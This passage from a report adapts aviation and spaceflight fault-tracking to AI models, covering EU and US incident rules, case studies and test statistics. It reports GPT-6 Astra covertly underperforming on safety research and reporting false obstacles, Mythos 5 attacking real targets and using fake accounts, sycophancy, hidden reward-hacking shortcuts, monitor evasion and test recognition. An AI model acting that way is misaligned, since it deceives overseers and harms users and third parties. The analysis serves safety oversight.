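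Numbering would also require a rule for when to reopen an old number and when to issue a new one. Software vulnerabilities mostly don't raise this problem, because a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines of code and show that a new version no longer contains them. A model's tendency to leave the sandbox can't be traced to particular lines, and the same behaviour might return in the next model for a different reason.

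Many faults are discovered only when people outside the company use a model. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that these people have no reliable way to report what they find. They propose a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who submit them. They want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also propose shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects.

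The third part matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. In July 2026, OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same problem, and Anthropic found incidents up to three months old. A system for sharing reports would make such searches routine and also reach small companies that do not follow their competitors' announcements.

More reports would bring more work, and some would be duplicates or complaints about behaviour the developer intended. Duplicates are still evidence of how common a fault is, provided someone attaches them to the right entry. Developers would also be tempted to count reports received and closed, which can lead them to close problems that haven't been resolved, as happened in Marshall's drive to clear old shuttle problems.

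### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and for the general-purpose models that many products run on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that providers of high-risk systems must maintain a risk management system, technical documentation and records of the system's operation. Under Article 9, the provider must judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are both acceptable, which resembles the two-step test for medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

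The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as recruitment until December 2027 at the latest.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents without undue delay. One way they can show that they comply is to follow a code of practice published in July 2025. It sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

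In the United States, individual states have made the main rules so far. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give their dates.

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
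| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers a reason to write that they "may review faults as appropriate", which they cannot violate, instead of promising to review every open fault within 30 days. The Illinois audits could help if auditors examine how a company handles its known faults. An audit that checks only whether the company followed its own procedures would not reveal that the procedures were weak.

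### Reporting an incident and tracking a fault

An incident is an event, while a fault is a condition that may cause the event to happen again. Suppose a model sometimes deletes files that users have told it to leave alone. If the model wipes a hospital's records and patients are harmed, the developer must report a serious incident. The developer could report it on time and help the hospital restore its data without fixing the fault, which would remain in every product that uses the model.

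The developer might also have seen the same fault in testing for a year without having to report it. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The partner's sandbox incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity, would probably not qualify. A narrow definition is reasonable for emergency reports, since an agency that received every minor fault would struggle to spot the urgent ones, but it means that the incident laws cannot replace a register.

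Reporting deadlines can hinder tracking. Within 72 hours a developer may know what happened but not why, so its first report will often describe an unexplained anomaly. If three hospitals lose files in different months, the developer could file three reports on time without connecting them, as could have happened with the armoured-vehicle fires. A field for the fault's reference number would show that the reports are connected.

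The European code's four-weekly updates come closest to tracking unresolved problems, but they continue only until the developer considers the incident resolved. If that means only that a hospital has its files back, the updates will stop while the fault remains. EASA's stricter definition of a resolved problem avoids this.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can find it especially hard to learn about the model's faults. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to examine a recruitment system that uses an outside model to read CVs and score applicants. The system's provider is responsible for complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence the provider needs. The Act does require model developers to give such customers technical documentation. But if the model misreads a certain layout of CV, the provider needs to know about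 that fault, which versions have it and whether a fix is coming. An aircraft maker would receive a list of such open problems from its engine supplier, whereas an incident report about the model sent to a regulator may never reach the recruitment company.

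## Classifying and closing faults in AI models

Before a developer could send customers a list of a model's open problems, someone would have to classify each problem and decide when to take it off the list. Five faults that became public in 2025 and 2026 show how well the procedures for aircraft and spacecraft work on AI models.

Each fault below gets two ratings from JPL's system. The first rates the fault's effect from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major), and the second rates confidence in the cause and fix from 1 (high) to 4 (low). A fault rated at least 2 for effect and at least 3 for confidence is a Red Flag, which a manager has to sign for. The ratings are this report's judgements based on public evidence, and developers using their own records might rate the faults differently.

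### Bugs outside the model

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain about worse or inconsistent answers. The problem looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model. The first was a routing bug that sent requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted some output, and the third was an error in compiling code for the chips. The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

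The bugs impaired a function, so they are at least Functional in the aviation scheme. A supplier that cannot rule out a serious effect must choose the higher class, Significant, and Anthropic cannot rule one out because it cannot know everything its customers do with Claude. Their effect rating is 2, for an appreciable loss of function.

While Anthropic had only complaints, the confidence rating would have been 4. On 12 September the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that engineers had found the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each, but were still monitoring the results. That corresponds to a rating of 3, which is still a Red Flag. On 17 September Anthropic marked the incident as resolved, which would make the rating 1.

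FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the routing fix on Amazon's Bedrock to 18 September. The status page may have covered only Anthropic's own service, but a company that used Claude through Amazon could have seen the problem marked "resolved" a day before the fix was complete on Bedrock. A separate entry for each platform would prevent this, just as a separate entry for each software version prevents the same confusion between versions.

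The engineering procedures fit this fault better than they fit the other four because the bugs were in ordinary software. Engineers could undo a change without retraining the model and check whether the problem stopped.

### A warning that user ratings overruled

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In an account that lennxa quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the updated model fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

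According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers warned before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without adding a test for it to its release checks. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

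Under the engineering procedures, the testers' remark would have become a problem report. The missing test could not have gone into the Process class, because EASA reserves that class for lapses that cannot affect safety or function. The worst credible outcome is that the model encourages someone in a mental health crisis to act on a dangerous impulse, so the effect rating is 3. Nobody knew the cause and there was no fix, so the confidence rating is 4. OpenAI could still have released the update, but only if a named person signed for it.

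The user trial could not have settled the testers' doubts, because people often like flattery and a sycophantic model should do well in such a trial. If a sycophantic update had a 90% chance of pleasing the users and a sound one had a 70% chance, the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried, because it would multiply the odds that the update was sycophantic by 9/7. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated tests and user trials.

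In OpenAI's defence, the newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and hard to diagnose. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. A company that stopped a launch over every vague doubt would release very little. But a specific test for flattery might have taken OpenAI only a few days.

OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites differing explanations for the fault. A model designer blamed the original system prompt, while OpenAI's head of model behaviour said the company had not incorporated user feedback with enough nuance. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

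After the rollback, the confidence rating would be 2, because the cause was uncertain but removing the update also removed the symptom. The fault would therefore lose its Red Flag under JPL's rules. That is reasonable for the restored model, but the next update might use the same kind of feedback and bring the fault back. OpenAI could close the entry for the withdrawn update, but it should open another for the next one. In a lasting change, OpenAI now allows problems such as deception and unreliability to formally block a launch, the journalist Franzen reported.

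### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Its researchers had first noticed on 20 August that the model did poor work on safety research, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. One project, on sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

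OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. The researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

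The researchers then removed groups of runs to see what accounted for the difference.

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also, runs whose written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also, runs whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the poor work therefore came without any visible decision to do it. Ethical doubt accompanied the drop but may not have caused it.

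The same behaviour appeared in OpenAI's daily work. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low because they count only cases in which the model wrote the decision down. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the sessions that first worried its staff.

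The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI found two possible causes but could not confirm either. In some tests, one of the programs that assigned the rewards scored silent underperformance higher than both full help and an open refusal. A set of example answers also made models more likely to invent limits on what they had permission to do.

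One OpenAI experiment came close to showing that the example answers caused the fault. OpenAI estimated how those answers had changed the model's internal settings and subtracted that change from the finished model, and the gap disappeared. But OpenAI only removed the fault and did not then reintroduce it. Its other experiments did not show that the example answers could produce the fault by themselves, and the subtraction might have altered something else that mattered.

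The effect rating is at least 2 because Astra completed about 40% fewer items. A 3 would be reasonable where the research decides whether another model is safe to release, because a researcher might conclude that nobody can evade a monitor when Astra had not seriously tried. The confidence rating is 4 because OpenAI has not established the cause or verified a fix. The fault is therefore a Red Flag whether the effect rating is 2 or 3.

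The complaints received by launch day were enough for a rating of 4, although the matched tests may not have existed yet. Under JPL's rules, a manager would have had to record the possible effects and the reason for accepting them in writing before the release.

People disagreed about Astra's motive. Zvi called silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. The OpenAI employee known as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, replied that a well-aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

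Reviewers can rate the fault without settling this argument, because the fault harms the research whatever Astra's motive. The motive matters more when choosing a fix. Training Astra to be less cautious might correct behavior caused by discomfort, but it would not stop deliberate obstruction.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, ways to pass a check without properly doing the task. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which a check of the reasoning alone would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

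Google did not intend the penalty as a fix, and cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But a developer that had adopted the penalty as a fix, and counted only the shortcuts that the model discussed, could have claimed a confidence rating of 2, which requires only that a fix prevent the observed symptom. The claim would have looked sound because the model discussed shortcuts much less often.

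The unmentioned shortcuts show that the fix treats only the symptom, so the right rating is 3. It would be 4 if the developer were also unsure why the model took shortcuts. The effect rating is 2 because a shortcut can make unfinished work look finished. The fault is a Red Flag whether the first rating is 3 or 4.

To close such a fault, a developer needs a measurement that the fix does not directly change. For shortcuts, that means checking the finished work. Reading the model's reasoning is still useful. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

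Removing a model's visible misbehaviour can make the remaining misbehaviour harder to find, even when nobody penalises the model's reasoning. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi quotes on Astra, saw Astra's silent underperformance as an example.

### Fewer attacks, more suspicion

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and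 used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no real-world harm.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the tendency remained in the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When the simulation also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

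They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its assignment.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
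| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may not mean that the fault was repaired. Three other models also did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own replays, starting the attack in 0–13% of them compared with 83% for Mythos 5, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

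Suppose a model attacks in 30% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, testers will see attacks in only 1.5% of them (0.05 × 0.30). Thousands more test runs would make the 1.5% estimate more precise, but the rate in real use could still be 30%.

GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack real targets, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The table's zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than its zero for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

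The effect rating is 3, because an attack on widely used software could do great damage. The confidence rating is 4, because the cause is unproven and the fix is uncertain. The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for completing tasks, but they describe their evidence as indirect. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes another incident there less likely, but many customers need models that can use the internet.

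Before closing such a fault, a developer should also look for other cases. Anthropic had separate incidents in tests run with another partner. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

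That result is fairly strong evidence, since the search found all four known cases. But when Claude reviews Claude, it could miss cases by accepting the model's faulty reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

### The ratings compared

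| Fault | Effect | Confidence | Red Flag? | What could justify closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's infrastructure bugs | 2 | 1 | No | Confirmation that the fix works on every platform |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, after the rollback | 3 | 2 | No | The rollback for the withdrawn update; a specific test for each later one |
| Astra's poor safety research | 2 or 3 | 4 | Yes | An established cause, and no gap when OpenAI repeats the matched tasks |
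| Hidden shortcuts in Google's training run | 2 | 3 | Yes | Fewer shortcuts in the finished work |
| Mythos 5's attacks | 3 | 4 | Yes | Low rates in real use or in tests that models cannot recognise |

The sycophancy entry has no Red Flag, even though its effect rating is the highest possible and its cause has not been established. OpenAI could get the same result for Astra by releasing a version with the influence of the example answers subtracted. If the gap stayed closed, the company could claim a rating of 2 without learning why the gap had appeared. Goddard's stricter definition, which keeps the flag while the root cause is unknown, would be safer for AI models.

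### Where the procedures break down

An aircraft engineer can check a warning that sounds after three seconds against a requirement of two seconds. No document specifies what a chatbot should say in every conversation, so GPT-4o's testers had no requirement to cite when the model felt wrong. Developers can partly make up for this by comparing a model with its predecessor, or by comparing its work on two versions of the same task. OpenAI used matched tasks to measure the gap behind vague complaints about Astra. But a comparison will not reveal a fault that affects both sides of it equally.

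Severity is harder to assign because it depends heavily on the user. Flattery does little damage when a programmer wants help naming a variable, but it could be dangerous for someone considering stopping their medication. If the developer follows the aviation rule for suppliers, nearly every fault in a general-purpose model becomes Significant, and the class no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first. An aircraft maker can lower a supplier's rating after studying the installation, but when people use a chatbot directly, no company in between does that work. A developer could instead rate each fault separately for a few common uses, such as supervised coding, unsupervised work online and emotional support.

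A single root cause may be impossible to find when several parts of training contribute to a fault. Astra's fault might have come from the reward program, the example answers and earlier safety training acting together, in which case there would be no single part to replace. Developers also cannot predict such faults from a model's general ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI, in another set of tests, found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and concluded that the details of training mattered a great deal.

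Retraining a model to fix one fault can also change its other behaviour. OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to stop before finishing difficult tasks. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised and less reliable in explaining what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also had to adjust when that model refused requests, after finding that tricks for bypassing its safeguards worked better than before.

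After retraining a model, a developer has to repeat the test for every fault in the register, including the closed ones, whereas engineers who replace a valve can usually test only the valve and the parts it affects. With 200 faults and three releases a year, that is 600 tests a year. Computers can run many of them, but a person still has to investigate the results that change.

A passed retest is also weaker evidence that a fault is fixed when the model may recognise the test. Asking the model what it did is unreliable too. In AISI's cheating tests, models described their own rule-breaking as wrong in less than half of cases. Developers therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, although they have less control over the conditions there.

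### What still works

The aviation rule gives each report only the highest class that fits, and a developer can apply it without knowing how a model works. It would have stopped OpenAI from treating the missing sycophancy test as a gap in paperwork. Even if most faults in a general-purpose model are classed as Significant, the developer must still justify any lower class.

The two separate ratings are more useful for setting priorities than severity alone. Claude's infrastructure bugs and Astra's poor safety research can both have an effect rating of 2, so a list sorted only by severity would put them side by side. But Anthropic knew what had gone wrong and had fixed it, while OpenAI was still looking for the cause months after its staff first complained. A manager who has never trained a model can see that difference in the confidence rating.

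Having a named person accept a risk also works for AI. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Putting a name to a cancelled release is easier than putting one to a decision to proceed with a Red Flag, but a signature matters more in the second case. It gives colleagues someone to question and makes it harder for a group to overlook a doubt like that of GPT-4o's testers, though it does not improve anyone's judgement.

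An expiry date would keep that decision from lasting indefinitely. OpenAI could have accepted Astra's fault for 90 days from the launch, until 2 December, or until the next model if that came sooner. A new version should end an acceptance because retraining can change a fault without warning. If the fault was still open on 2 December, someone would have had to sign again or restrict the model's use. OpenAI could stop using Astra for safety research, as the researcher with the stalled project had already done, but withdrawing it from every customer would be out of proportion.

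### Is the comparison with aircraft misleading?

Aircraft engineers know what each part they design is for and can take a broken one apart, whereas developers of AI models design the training but often cannot explain the resulting behaviour. A critic could argue that ratings devised for solder joints and valves turn guesses about AI into official-looking numbers that managers will trust too much. The record in spaceflight gives this objection some support, since NASA did not publish evidence that Red Flag problems recurred more often than others.

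Engineers developed these procedures for situations they did not understand. A confidence rating of 4 means that nobody knows the cause or trusts the fix, whether the fault is in Astra or in a spacecraft computer that restarts once in 200 rehearsals. The worst decisions about the shuttle came partly from procedures that let managers continue without properly answering warnings, and not only from ignorance of rubber or foam. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with GPT-4o, and could have avoided it without a theory of neural networks.

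The critic is right about procedures that depend on a known mechanism or a stable failure rate. A developer should not copy the FAA's numerical risk limits, or treat a clean retest as proof of a repair, just because these work for aircraft. A confidence rating of 1 may also be almost impossible to justify for a fault in a trained model. Many Red Flags would then stay open for years, and managers might sign them out of habit, as Mulloy did when he waived the shuttle's launch constraint six times in a row. A developer could reduce this danger by sending only faults with an effect rating of 3 to its most senior managers. Giving faults better ratings to shorten the list would hide the risk that the ratings are meant to show.

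An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test has a close counterpart in carmaking. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise check how models behave in ordinary use, but the fault will be much harder to repair. Volkswagen's engineers could remove the detection software they had written, but Anthropic and OpenAI now have to correct a tendency that no one there wrote into their models.

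## Estimating and updating the residual risk of a deployed model

A developer that leaves a fault unresolved has to estimate how often it will cause harm. Often the only evidence is a set of tests in which nothing went wrong. Such tests put an upper limit on the failure rate, but they cannot show that failure is impossible.

### What clean tests show

Suppose a model has the same independent chance *p* of failing in each use. As in the infusion-pump example, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

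(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could fail up to 30,000 times a day. The real number may be zero, but lowering this upper limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure. Each failure that testers find raises the limit.

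| Failures in 10,000 tests | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 105,000 |

A developer that finds one failure, patches it and reports the other 9,999 tests as clean is claiming the result in the top row without the evidence for it, because those tests ran on the unpatched model.

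The limit also assumes somebody notices every failure. If a checker catches only a share *s* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so a checker that misses half of them doubles the limit. This correction can be large, since OpenAI's monitors missed most of the sessions that first worried its staff about GPT-6 Astra.

### How many clean runs support a fix

Suppose a fault appeared in 1% of runs before a fix. If the fix did nothing, the chance of *n* clean runs afterwards would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. For a rarer fault, it would take more runs to get below 5%.

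| Rate before the fix | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The team whose spacecraft computer restarted once in 200 rehearsals would need 598 clean rehearsals, not 20. Even that would be optimistic, because the original rate can't be estimated reliably from a single restart. A fault seen in 3 of 300 runs might have a true rate of 0.3% rather than 1%, which would raise the requirement from 299 clean runs to about 1,000.

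The runs in the table rule out only a fix that did nothing. If a fix halved a 1% rate, 299 runs would still all be clean 22% of the time. To claim a tenfold improvement, a developer has to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 clean runs.

Testing each fault 299 times per release would take about 180,000 runs a year for a register with 200 such faults and three releases a year. About 1 in 20 fixes that have no effect would still pass by chance.

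A fix can also create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can raise the failure rate. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

### What breaks these sums

The formula assumes that tests are a random sample of real use. Evaluators can learn little about how a model talks to someone in distress from 10,000 exam questions, or about how it responds to other prompts from 10,000 runs of one prompt. Littlewood and Strigini give the same warning about conventional software, which can seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another.

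Attackers choose their prompts deliberately and can send the same one many times. If a prompt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer on each attempt, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling drew harmful answers from supposedly safe models for significantly more prompts than a single attempt did.

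Every copy of a model has the same faults, so many failures can happen at once. If failures average 30,000 a day, all 900,000 in a 30-day month could occur on the day a news story prompts millions of people to ask similar questions.

Shared faults also make copies poor backups for each other. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each fails independently on 1 input in a million, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is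 more likely to fail on it too. A developer that uses one model to check a closely related one has even less reason to estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates.

Finally, models can recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged which came from tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Many tests were recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". This shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, but not that it behaved differently in them. In 1.2–26.8% of alignment test runs, though, it reasoned without prompting that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

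### The limits of testing very reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

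Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. If the only evidence is that software has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, they put the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing at *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). It therefore has a 50% chance of running for another *t*<sub>0</sub> hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

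Removing faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because the common ones appear first. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Standards have dealt with this problem differently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Under British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so anyone who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection.

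A popular AI model avoids part of this difficulty, as the Alaris pump did, because people use it so much. At 100 million uses a day, it reaches 300 million in three days. But users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, someone has to notice the failures, and the developer may replace the model within months. The nuclear rule seems the best one to copy. If an AI agent could wipe a hospital's records, the decision to give it access should not rely on a failure rate lower than anyone has measured.

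### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A pass-or-fail test discards information, because a near miss and a firm refusal both count as passes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that each prompt will produce a bad answer, called its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 would pass almost any test, but its elicitation probability is not zero.

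Much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that the top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by a third again. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60, even though none of the first 1,000 would have looked alarming.

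In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method based on a bell curve gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

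A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true risk could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. The experiments also leave out much of what makes deployment difficult. Most measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of every harmful answer. The simulated attackers did not learn from the model's replies, and the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast.

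Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, but expect the method to extend to billions. Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability models applies here too. Experiments can check such a model only where failures are common enough to observe, and it may not hold where they are rarer. A low forecast therefore supports going ahead with a release much less strongly than a high forecast supports delaying it.

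Later researchers have found cheaper ways to measure rare failures:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, in which testers steer a model towards harmful answers and then correct for how much the steering raised their probability.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model alone but spend more of the sampling budget on half-written answers that seem to be heading for the failure.
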